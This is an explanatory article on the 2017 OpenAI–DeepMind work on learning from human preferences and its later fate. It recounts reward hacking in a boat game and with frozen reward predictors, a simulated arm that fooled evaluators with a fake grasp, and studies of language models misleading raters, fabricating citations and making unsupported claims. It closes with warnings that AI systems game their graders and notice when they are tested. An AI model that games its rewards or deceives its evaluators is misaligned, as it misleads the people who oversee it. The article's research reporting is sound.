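# How OpenAI and DeepMind framed learning from human preferences as alignment in 2017

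## What did OpenAI and DeepMind announce in June 2017, and why did they work together?

Learning from human preferences is a way of training an AI system without writing its goal in code. People compare examples of what the system does and say which they prefer, and the system infers the goal from their answers. These methods later became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. On 12 June 2017 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published a joint version that could handle much more complicated tasks than its predecessors. A person watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

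*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) had six authors: Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind. Leike, Martic and Legg explained the paper the same day in a blog post, *Learning through human feedback* (2017). OpenAI's post followed on 13 June, signed by Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray, who was not an author of the paper.

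Both laboratories presented the result as safety research. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Amodei, Christiano and Ray began by claiming that one step towards safe AI is "to remove the need for humans to write goal functions", since a goal that is slightly wrong can produce dangerous behaviour. DeepMind's post made nearly the same point. Neither post uses the word "alignment", now the usual name for the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue, though the paper mentions "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems". In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leike said researchers were "unfortunately stuck with" the term "AI safety", which he disliked because it hints that the rest of AI research is unsafe.

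### Reward functions and the CoastRunners boat

The RL in that phrase is reinforcement learning, which trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a physics simulator and receives a number, the reward, for its actions. The training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as it can over time. Programmers normally write the rule that assigns rewards, called the reward function. In practice, this function defines the agent's goal, because the training process has no other information about what the programmers wanted. This causes little trouble in Go, where a short script can check who has won.

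Six months earlier, OpenAI had published an example of a faulty reward function causing trouble. In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Amodei described an agent they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players understand that the goal is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, and the OpenAI researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a fast race. The agent found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a wide circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It never finished the race, yet it scored about 20 percent more on average than human players.

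This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The training had worked, since going in circles was the best strategy under the reward function it used. Researchers at DeepMind (2020) later explained that the points for hitting targets were a shaping reward, an extra reward given along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn, and that adding them had changed which strategy was best. In a July 2017 interview, Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Amodei drew the broader lesson that a small change in the reward can cause a large change in behaviour, and that a person who reads the reward function may think they know what it will lead to and be quite wrong.

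Clark and Amodei had listed some possible remedies in 2016. An agent could imitate human players, learn the usual goal of a racing game from many similar games, or have people rate its behaviour. Clark and Amodei guessed that "a very small amount of evaluative feedback" might have kept the boat out of the lagoon. The June 2017 work developed this last suggestion but did not test the guess. Christiano and colleagues ran their benchmark experiments on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, which did not include CoastRunners.

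### The research agenda behind the paper

The boat illustrated one of several worries. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published a year before the announcement, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had set out five research problems concerning accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Christiano was a co-author, so two of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper had helped write the research agenda it contributed to. The five problems were side effects, reward hacking, scalable supervision, safe exploration (how an agent can try things without doing damage) and distributional shift (what happens when conditions differ from training). Amodei told Wiblin that the new paper belonged to "the reward hacking, scalable supervision side of things".

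Amodei, Olah and colleagues explained both with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward whenever it sees no mess, it could switch off its camera or cover the mess with something it cannot see through. This is reward hacking again, and the fault lies in the goal the designer wrote.

Scalable supervision starts from a different difficulty. Here the designer has a reliable way to find out what is wanted, namely asking people, but cannot afford to use it often. The robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone. It could get every case right by asking everyone in the office about every object, and nobody would buy a robot that did. So it has to generalise from a few answers, and it may generalise badly. (The paper's abstract has "scalable supervision" and its main text "scalable oversight", for the same thing.)

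The 2017 method doesn't require anyone to write a reward function, which avoids the risk of writing a faulty one. Instead, a neural network called a reward predictor uses a human evaluator's choices to estimate how much reward each piece of behaviour deserves. The evaluator looks at less than 1 percent of what the agent does.

Amodei had described something very similar in August 2016, in a conversation that the Future of Life Institute published as Conn (2016), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*. Amodei said that a system that cannot ask about every little action might need a "cheaper proxy that predicts whether a human is happy", and that if the proxy went wrong, the system could do something unpredictable. The 2017 result seems best read the same way. It replaces the risk that a programmer writes the wrong goal with the risk that a network guesses the wrong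 goal from a limited number of answers, and whether that is an improvement depends on how well the network guesses.

### Two laboratories and their reasons

OpenAI was about eighteen months old in July 2017. Amodei told Wiblin that it had about 55 staff and was funded by donations, mainly from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dustin Moskovitz. Its safety team was Amodei and Christiano, both of whom had worked on the joint paper, and a third person was due to start within weeks. DeepMind also had a technical AI safety team, which included Leike. Amodei thought the two laboratories were more like each other than like anyone else. Both concentrated on reinforcement learning and thought about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match people across most intellectual tasks. These similarities made them natural partners as well as each other's most obvious rivals.

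OpenAI gave no reason for the partnership in its post beyond a plan to keep collaborating on long-term safety. In DeepMind's post, Leike and colleagues wrote that laboratories should do safety research openly and together, so that good practice spreads to as many developers as possible. They mentioned the work alongside DeepMind's role in founding the Partnership on AI, an industry body.

When Wiblin asked how AI developers could avoid an arms race in which each hurries ahead without regard to safety, Amodei answered that the collaboration was partly a response to that worry. Amodei and some of DeepMind's founders had known one another for a while. When people at the leading organisations are friends and work together, Amodei said, this "reduces the probability of any kind of conflict", because they have less to fear from one another and can talk through disagreements. Getting AI organisations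 to cooperate was a small part of the OpenAI safety team's job. Amodei expected more organisations to enter the field once they saw how powerful AI was, and hoped that they would cooperate too, but admitted that this was "not an easy thing".

DeepMind's aim was fairly easy to meet, because publishing a method does much to spread it. Amodei's was much harder, because it needs trust that survives when one side could gain a lot by breaking it, and a paper by six researchers who already agreed about safety does not test that trust. Neither post included a promise about how fast either laboratory would build or release its systems. 80,000 Hours nonetheless told its readers that OpenAI was cooperating closely with DeepMind to ensure that "there's no race to deploy technologies before they're shown to be safe", which was a good deal more than Amodei had claimed.

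### What the collaboration led to

The partnership soon became part of how OpenAI described itself to the public. In October 2017, its researchers cited the work with DeepMind in an article for general readers, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted as *Protecting Against AI's Existential Threat* (2017). They wrote that the way to keep AI from threatening humanity was to teach it to work with humans, a bolder claim than the "one step" in the June announcement.

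Leike gave Wiblin and Harris a more modest account from DeepMind's side. He said that the two teams had "just started" to collaborate on technical safety and that follow-up work was under way, and he wished the laboratories would work together more closely. The interview came out in March 2018 but probably took place in the autumn of 2017, since Wiblin mentions having spoken to Amodei "a few months ago".

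The follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), appeared in November 2018. It again had six authors, four from DeepMind and two from OpenAI, but only Leike, Legg and Amodei had worked on the first paper. The researchers wanted to address two weaknesses of learning by comparison alone. An agent that begins by acting at random rarely does anything worth comparing, and a person who picks between clips conveys only a few hundred bits of information an hour. The researchers therefore had the agent imitate recordings of an expert player first and then improve through comparisons.

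Combining the comparisons with the recordings beat pure imitation in seven of nine Atari games and exceeded human performance in two, Pong and Enduro. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player has to explore a lot before scoring, comparisons without the recordings produced no progress. The recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In most of these runs, however, a program that could read the true game score made the choices instead of a human. When Ibarz and colleagues used human contractors, results were clearly worse in three games.

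The 2018 paper also showed that agents can exploit a learned reward function much as they can a handwritten one, the fault that CoastRunners had illustrated. The researchers took reward predictors from successful runs, froze them so that they received no more human judgements, and trained new agents against them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the real game score collapsed. Such failures lasted only with frozen predictors, because when human judgements kept arriving during training, the evaluator could mark down an exploit soon after it became common.

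Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in early 2021 and by 2023 was co-leading its "superalignment" team, which worked on aligning systems more capable than people (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). An unofficial wiki page, EA Crux Project's *Jan Leike*, now lists Leike as head of alignment at Anthropic, which Amodei, Brown and other former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021. In 2017, Amodei had left open whether cooperation would survive the arrival of more organisations, and Anthropic became one of those organisations.

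A plan that took shape in September 2026 may partly answer this question. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to set up a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves.

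The AI safety organisation planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is a different kind of cooperation from a joint paper. A Chinese summary of the plans, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists support for outside testing of models before release, rules for reporting safety incidents and accreditation of auditors. Christiano, now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is among those being discussed as science adviser. Coordination on this scale raises a question of competition law, although according to Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*, an OpenAI executive said that the companies needed no exemption.

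In 李's account, friendship between researchers did little to move the plan ahead. The White House had considered a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly objected. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in any further. Meta and many developers of open models will probably fall outside the first round of assessments.

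## Why did the two posts call human comparisons a safer and scalable way to set goals?

A programmer who wants a robot to scramble an egg has to write a reward function that works from the robot's sensor readings, so the programmer rewards something measurable that roughly goes with a scrambled egg. Christiano and colleagues used this example to explain why a goal written in code is often only a proxy for the real one. An agent can do well on the proxy without doing what anybody wanted, as the CoastRunners boat did. Both posts warned that such mistakes could be dangerous, although the failures they showed were all harmless and came from games and simulators.

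Their remedy relies on the fact that people can often recognise what they cannot specify. Most people can tell a good backflip from a bad one, but few could define one by joint angles and speeds. OpenAI called the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify". A person also can't easily show the robot what to do, because a one-legged machine moves nothing like a human body. Their approach therefore has people judge what the agent does, and the system works out the goal from those judgements.

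The argument also depends on a goal learned from judgements being closer to what people want than one a programmer would have written. Neither laboratory argued for this directly. Leike and colleagues came closest when they wrote that a person who keeps giving feedback can "spot and correct any undesired behaviours". This is an advantage over a fixed reward function, which, if wrong, stays wrong until a programmer notices and rewrites it. But "any" is too strong, because the evaluator sees only a small fraction of what the agent does.

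OpenAI said it hoped for "safe AI systems capable of learning human-centric goals", and its post used the word "align" only to remark that feedback need not align with a game's own scoring. In the paper, "misalignment" comes up only after an opening paragraph about another benefit, extending reinforcement learning to tasks whose goals are hard to write down. *Gathering human feedback*, published when OpenAI released code for the method in August 2017, gave both purposes in one sentence. By November 2018 the vocabulary had changed, though the aim was much the same. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed learning reward functions from feedback to solve "the agent alignment problem", meaning how to create agents that act as their users intend.

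### How a choice between clips becomes a reward

The method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
2. The program cuts pairs of short clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to the evaluator, who can answer "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell".
3. The reward predictor trains on all the answers so far, and the agent then learns from the updated predictions.

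The predictor gives a number to each moment of behaviour. Adding up these numbers over a clip gives its total predicted reward, R1 for the first clip and R2 for the second. A formula then turns the two totals into the probability that a person will prefer the first clip:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{\exp(R_1)}{\exp(R_1)+\exp(R_2)}$$

If R1 is 2 and R2 is 1, the predicted probability that the evaluator prefers the first clip is 0.73. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the evaluator's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the evaluator picked the first clip and 1.31 if the evaluator picked the second. The algorithm adjusts the network to minimize the total penalty over all the recorded choices, so if people keep preferring clips like the second one, the predicted reward for such behaviour rises. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program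 discards "can't tell" answers.

Christiano and colleagues corrected the formula by assuming a 10 percent chance that an answer is random, because people make some mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. This lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 (nine tenths of 0.73, plus one tenth of 0.5). It also caps the predicted probability at 0.95, which limits the effect of a single careless click.

The formula comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Christiano and colleagues compared it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the odds of a win. Only the gap between two rewards matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. The predictor therefore learns that one behaviour is better than another, but the formula has no threshold for what is good enough or unacceptable.

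The researchers found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them. In the robotics tasks, a predictor trained on comparisons also worked much better than one trained on exact scores, while in the Atari games neither had a consistent advantage. The predictor learned much more per answer from clips of a second or two than from single frames, and people could compare the clips nearly as fast.

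The broad ideas were mostly not new. Riad Akrour and colleagues had used the same basic approach in 2012 and 2014, with people comparing whole runs of much simpler systems. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli had used comparisons between pairs of short clips in 2012, but with simulated human answers. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's TAMER system had learned a reward function from human ratings. Christiano and colleagues credited all of them and said their own contribution was scaling the approach up to modern deep reinforcement learning, with robots that had dozens of moving parts and games that the system saw only as images. OpenAI's post acknowledged earlier work on human feedback in one sentence, while DeepMind's mentioned none.

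### Results on simulated robots and Atari games

For most of the experiments, the researchers chose tasks that already had a reward function, hid it from the agent, and used it afterwards to measure how well the agent had done. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screen and kept episodes running after a robot fell over, because the agent could have learned something about the goal from the score or from an early ending. They compared agents trained on human choices with agents trained on the choices of a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward, and with agents trained on the true reward by ordinary reinforcement learning.

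On the eight robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, although it was less stable. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except in a task called Ant, where they worked clearly better. The researchers attributed this to having asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

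The Atari results were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. Agents trained on the program's answers came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider, Pong, Seaquest and Qbert, but never in Space Invaders or Breakout. Agents trained on human answers usually did as well as those or slightly worse. They could not get past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. Leike and colleagues admitted that the system "failed to work at all" in some games, and named Qbert and Breakout. OpenAI left these failures out and used an animation of Breakout to illustrate what its agents had learned.

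In Enduro, a driving game, an agent trained on human feedback did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the game's score. An agent that starts by acting at random almost never overtakes another car, so it learns very little from the score. Human evaluators helped by rewarding any progress towards overtaking. Leike and colleagues called the result "superhuman". According to the paper, it was about as good as DQN, an earlier DeepMind algorithm that learns from the score alone.

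In the 2017 paper, all the curves for human feedback come from single runs, while the others are averages of three or five. Reinforcement learning can give quite different results from one run to the next, so small gaps between the results for human feedback and for the program probably mean little. Matthew Rahtz independently rebuilt the method as a side project, which took eight months and about $850 of computing, and described the work in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). Settings that had worked on a very simple task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, succeeded only one time in three when Rahtz reran them.

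A larger limit is that the experiments always measured success by the task's own handwritten reward function, so a perfect result would mean that the method had recovered a goal somebody had already written. The experiments are good evidence that comparisons can convey a goal, but they cannot show that a learned goal is safer than a written one, because the written one is correct by definition in these tests.

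### The backflip, in the posts and in the paper

Only three demonstrations had goals that the environment did not already reward: the backflip, a two-legged robot running on one leg, and an Enduro car that kept level with the others instead of passing them. The researchers judged these results by eye. In the backflip task, the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. The Enduro car stayed level with other cars for much of the time, but changes in the background disrupted this.

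Leike and colleagues wrote that as little as 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert could be enough, and listed backflips among the things the system had learned this way. But Christiano and colleagues gave the feedback for all three demonstrations themselves, according to their paper. In the conference version, they made the same mistake in the introduction and contradicted it six pages later. Paid contractors with no knowledge of the method supplied the choices for six of the eight robotics tasks, so a non-expert might well have managed to teach the backflip too, though the researchers did not report trying this.

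The contractors also had more help than "non-expert" suggests. They had instructions to judge one robot first by how far its centre moved to the right, with its height as a tiebreaker. For Atari, they had to play the game for five minutes before they began. So somebody still wrote the goal down, but in English instead of code. English leaves more to the reader's judgement, which is arguably the point of the method, but like code, it can be incomplete or mistaken.

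The longer version of the paper also says it is "unclear how to hand-engineer a reward function" for the new behaviours. But OpenAI published one for the backflip, a few lines of code that reward the robot for rotating backwards, with more reward the higher it is off the ground. Amodei, Christiano and Ray wrote that it had taken them two hours and that it worked, though the flip was "a lot less elegant" than the one trained by feedback. The conference version leaves out the remark and calls the behaviours "hard-to-specify", which fits the evidence better. For the backflip, comparisons took about half as long as writing code and gave a result that the method's inventors thought was nicer. That is a gain in convenience and perhaps in quality, but not in safety, since neither flip was dangerous.

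### How much human time did it take?

The claim that the method is scalable has more quantitative support than the claim that it is safer. The posts describe earlier methods being "scaled up" and a system that "can be scaled to a variety of problems". The main obstacle to both was the amount of human attention required. An Atari agent in these experiments played for 50 million steps, which would take about 926 hours to watch at normal speed. People needed to see very little of this play because the reward predictor replaced the evaluator nearly all the time.

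The sources give different figures for how little human feedback the method needs. The paper's abstract says "less than 1%" of the agent's interactions, while DeepMind's post and the abstract that Christiano and colleagues supplied for the conference website say "around 0.1%". The paper and OpenAI's post include enough detail to calculate the share for three cases.

| Task | Comparisons | Footage shown | Agent's total experience | Share reviewed |
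|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 900 | 45 minutes | about 70 hours | about 1.1% |
| Atari game, usual goal | 5,500 | 5.1 hours | 926 hours | 0.55% |
| Enduro, keeping level | 1,300 | 1.2 hours | at most 74 hours | at least 1.6% |

The backflip figure assumes that each comparison used two 1.5-second clips. "Less than 1%" is right for the Atari games and slightly low for the demonstrations, while 0.1 percent is too low for all three. The 0.1 percent figure may come from the claim in the paper's conclusion that a learned reward reduces the human input needed by "roughly 3 orders of magnitude". The error does not undo the argument, since 1 percent is still a small share, but DeepMind's figure was too low by a factor of five to sixteen for these tasks.

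Computing and human labour already cost similar amounts. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run took about $25 of computing and five hours of labour, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that work on reducing the number of comparisons further was already bringing diminishing returns. Leike and colleagues, however, wrote that several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task was too many for real-world problems. Rahtz's experience supports them. Rahtz wrote in the notes to the published code that the main bottleneck in teaching an agent the Enduro task is how fast a person can label clips, with the first 500 choices taking about an hour.

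To save effort, the researchers tried to ask people only about the clips that would teach the system most. They trained three predictors and showed people the pairs on which the three disagreed most. OpenAI's post described this as how the system works, but in the paper, Christiano and colleagues called it "a crude approximation" and reported that in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Rahtz also had more success with random pairs and dropped the feature.

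### Would it scale to harder tasks?

Outside reaction was friendly but fairly restrained. Markus Wulfmeier, a robotics researcher at Oxford who was not involved, told The Verge for *This backflipping noodle has a lot to teach us about AI safety* (2017) that the work was "a small step in the right direction", and that for some simple tasks a programmer could define the goal faster. Most of the robotics benchmarks were tasks of this kind. Their reward functions are short formulas about position and speed, so using 700 comparisons to teach a robot to move to the right makes sense only as a test of the method.

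Leike was more optimistic in the same article, saying that the method already worked on simulated robots and on the more complex Atari games, "which suggests that the system will scale further". This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because moving from the robots to Atari took nearly eight times as many comparisons per task and gave worse results. If that trend continued, difficult tasks could become very expensive.

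Amodei seems to have seen the problem similarly. In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, he said that the results so far covered only very simple environments, and suggested that evaluators might convey more in less time if they could use language or point to the part of the screen they liked. He also said the approach might eventually be useful for tasks whose goals are hard to quantify, such as driving, writing and technical support.

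Rahtz questioned whether the predictor had learned anything general about what the evaluator wanted. By the end of training in Enduro, the evaluator had judged clips covering nearly every position the car could take on the track, so the predictor might have memorised the answers. This makes no practical difference in a simple game, but it would matter a great deal in a task with too many situations for anyone to cover. Those are the tasks that most need a scalable method.

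OpenAI's main reservation was about the evaluators. Amodei, Christiano and Ray wrote that a person who does not understand the task well will give less useful feedback, and that in some domains an agent can learn to trick the person judging it. A simulated robot arm had done this by only appearing to grasp an object.

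## What did the robot arm that fooled its evaluators show?

OpenAI's researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to grasp an object. The arm instead learned to put its gripper in the camera's line of sight to the object, which looked like a grasp on video. In OpenAI's post, Amodei, Christiano and Ray described this in one sentence and a short animation as an example of how agents can learn to "trick the evaluators". The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. The post said this addressed "this particular problem" and made no wider claim for the fix.

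They did not report how many times they trained the arm, how many comparisons they used, how often the fake grasp appeared, or how often the arm really grasped the object after the lines were added. One animation shows that this failure can happen, but not how common it is.

Neither the longer version of Christiano and colleagues' paper nor the one published at NeurIPS mentions the arm in its main text. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) credited the example to the paper anyway, although Leike and Legg had co-written both. A survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), credited the experiment to Krakovna and colleagues, as if they had trained the robot. By then two academic works had cited the anecdote, but neither added any data.

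### Why the fake grasp earned a high reward

Suppose that a real grasp and a fake one look identical on camera. An evaluator comparing them can only call a tie or guess, so each gets about half the votes. Under the formula that links rewards to choices, equal votes mean equal rewards. Both clips also look better than one of the hand waving about elsewhere, so both get a high reward. The reward predictor has correctly learned what the evaluator's answers contained.

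Training then favours whichever behaviour is easier to find, which is probably the fake. To block the camera's view of the object, the hand has to line up with it horizontally and vertically, but can be at almost any distance. A real grasp also needs the right distance, and fingers that close at the right moment. An agent that starts by moving at random will probably find the fake first, be rewarded for it and repeat it.

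More comparisons from the same camera would not have helped. The method allows for careless mistakes, which average out over many answers. The mistake about the arm doesn't average out, because everybody with that view makes it. Even a slightly informative picture might not be enough. If evaluators picked the real grasp 55 percent of the time, the rewards for the real and fake grasps would differ by only about 0.2 (the natural logarithm of 55/45). Collecting ten times as many answers would make the estimate of this gap more precise but wouldn't widen it.

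A better neural network would not have helped either. In the paper's robotics tasks, the predictor received the simulator's measurements, while evaluators saw only video. OpenAI did not say whether the arm's predictor worked the same way. If it did, it may have had all the data it needed to tell a real grasp from a fake one. But the evaluators' answers did not train it to make that distinction.

Christiano and colleagues had run into a milder form of this problem in their benchmarks. The standard robotics tasks penalize large torques, or turning forces, at the joints. People can't see torque in a video, so the researchers removed the penalty. That was a sensible way to make the benchmark fair, but someone who wanted a real robot to limit the strain on its motors would have needed another way to train it to do so.

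The arm's evaluators needed better information, and the white lines supplied it. A second camera would presumably have worked too, as would a clip long enough to show whether the hand lifted the object. But somebody first had to discover that the grasp was fake. That is fairly easy in a simulator, where a researcher can look from another angle or check the object's position, but it may be much harder in a task where nobody has a better view than the evaluator.

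A programmer could have avoided the arm's mistake by writing a reward function that used those positions directly. But handwritten goals for robot arms fail in other ways. Krakovna and colleagues described an arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but flipped the red block over instead because it earned reward for the height of the block's bottom face. Anyone watching would have marked that down at once. Human feedback and handwritten rewards can therefore each prevent some mistakes that the other allows. This is a weaker conclusion than the opening claim of OpenAI's post, that removing handwritten goals is a step towards safe AI.

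### Did the arm intend to deceive anyone?

OpenAI wrote that agents can "trick" evaluators, and Krakovna and colleagues wrote that this one "learned to fool" a human. The training method doesn't require the agent to plan a deception, though both verbs suggest that it did. Training made high-scoring behaviour more frequent, and the agent learned about the evaluator only through the scores. If real grasping had been easier than blocking the camera, the same process would have produced a real grasp.

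It is still fair to say the evaluators were fooled, even though the arm had no intent to fool them. The lack of intent is partly reassuring, because the arm was not going to look for a way round the white lines, although further training might have turned up another blind spot. It is less reassuring that even a very simple system can mislead people when a result can look different from what it is and the system has enough trial and error to find that difference.

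### The endless Pong rallies

Leike and colleagues described a different failure in DeepMind's post. Their agent played the Atari game Pong and kept hitting the ball back and forth instead of trying to win the point. They explained that this can happen when human feedback stops early in training. The agent continues to explore, so the predictor estimates rewards for situations that nobody has judged. If those estimates are too high, the agent learns to seek those situations out.

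Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout. The predictor learned only from clips of an agent that still played badly, and it captured only part of the true goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies became extremely long and repeated the same sequence of moves. One likely reason is that the agent loses most points early in training, so the clips from that period contain many missed balls and very few winning shots.

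The program that could read the true score gave all the answers in this test, according to the graph captions in the conference version of Christiano and colleagues' paper. The evaluator in these Pong runs was therefore never wrong, but the agent still learned the wrong thing. Christiano and colleagues averaged the Atari results over three runs with 5,500 answers each, and the robotics results over five runs with 700 each.

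The robot arm and the Pong agent both earned high predicted rewards for bad behaviour, but for different reasons. The evaluators misjudged the arm, and the predictor accurately learned their wrong answers. The Pong agent's rallies earned high predicted rewards because the predictor was inaccurate in situations that the evaluators' correct answers did not cover. Krakovna and colleagues made the same distinction in 2020 and noted that more feedback can correct an agent that exploits a predictor's inaccuracies.

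Continued feedback should work in Pong because an evaluator who sees a rally next to a winning shot will choose the winning shot. In the normal version of the method, evaluators compare clips throughout training, but less often as it goes on, at about half the rate once the agent has taken twice as many steps. For the Atari games, the researchers also trained the predictor on some early comparisons before the agent began learning from it. Otherwise the agent might have learned bad behavior that it could not unlearn.

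Christiano and colleagues wrote that collecting feedback during training prevents the system from "exploiting weaknesses of the learned reward function". This is a reasonable claim about predictor error, and the 2018 experiments with frozen predictors later supported it. It doesn't apply to the arm, because evaluators watching through the same camera would have judged the fake grasp to be good in each new comparison. A team that mistakes evaluator error for predictor error could spend a lot of money on extra comparisons when it needs a second camera.

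### From a camera angle to language models

Casper and colleagues used the arm to illustrate partial observability, in which evaluators do not see everything that matters. They classed this problem as tractable, meaning that better methods could reduce it without abandoning RLHF. But they classed a closely related problem, that people "can be misled, so their evaluations can be gamed", as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would no longer be RLHF. They admitted that the line between the two categories is not sharp.

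The arm's problem seems to be tractable, since a few lines fixed it. But Casper and colleagues also pointed out that a shortage of time, attention or care can have the same effect as missing information. The problem could carry over to language models in this way, because a person judging a long answer can see every word and may still not notice what is wrong with it. The survey cites work by Saunders and colleagues in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

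*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure the effect. The researchers had models answer questions about long passages and write short programs, before and after RLHF, and asked people to judge whether the results were correct. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each, and the ten students who judged programs had ten minutes for each. RLHF raised approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with one training signal and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent.

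Some of the details closely resemble the arm's behavior. The model fabricated evidence before and after training, but more convincingly afterwards. In the programming task, its faulty programs became harder to read and passed the simple checks that evaluators tended to write. But the programming model had not trained on human ratings. Its reward came from passing two easy tests, which Wen and colleagues chose because human evaluators relied on similar ones.

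These results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no support for the original claims. They called their counter-evidence partial in the blog version of their critique, so the question is still open. They also stressed in a post on the forum LessWrong that standard RLHF uses feedback from annotators, which differs in important ways from feedback from users. For now, the study by Wen and colleagues is more useful as a design for measuring the problem than as evidence of its size.

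*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI assistant trained for user satisfaction, in a setting that resembles the arm's quite closely. The assistant helps a customer in a virtual shop who can see only each product's price. Liang and colleagues took the cheapest of three products in each of 1,200 scenarios and varied what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted. The assistant knew that the product had the feature, knew that it lacked the feature, or had no information either way.

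The small open model Llama-3-8b told customers that the product had the feature in 11.8 percent of the cases where it did not before RLHF, and in 67.9 percent after. Where the assistant had no information, positive claims rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent. Liang and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to estimate which answers the model rated as likely. They concluded that it had mostly stopped reporting the facts, rather than become much more confused about them.

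Like the arm's evaluator, the customer cannot see what matters, and a pleasing claim is no harder for the assistant to make than a true one. Ratings collected after the customer had used the product would presumably supply the missing information, as the white lines did for the arm's evaluator. But a second AI model classified the assistant's claims, so these figures measure how often the assistant made unsupported claims, not how often people believed them.

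Evaluators could check for fake citations but often don't. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models. The fabrication rate was 4.8 percent in models that had only learned to predict text and 56.7 percent in models with further training. A scoring program that looked only at surface features of the citations scored the further-trained models' answers higher 86 percent of the time, largely because it rewarded quantity.

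Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, but it did not. The models might simply have been following the instruction to supply citations. Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven", because only an experiment that changed the reward during training could settle it.

Some evidence also counts against the simplest version of the story, in which people reward models for flattering them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) covers three datasets of human comparisons and finds that the preferred answers were only slightly more agreeable on average. In one dataset, people often marked agreeable answers down. This bears more on flattery than on the arm, because evaluators who couldn't recognise a fake grasp could reward it without liking fake grasps.

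### Christiano's warning in 2026

In November 2026, Christiano spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a series hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*, for Forbes Australia, that Christiano warned of a high risk that AI would take over within three years. Field summarised part of the warning as saying that AI systems are learning to game the process that grades them. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) quoted Christiano as saying that "AI systems, when tested, can become aware that they are being tested". Christiano added that they already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

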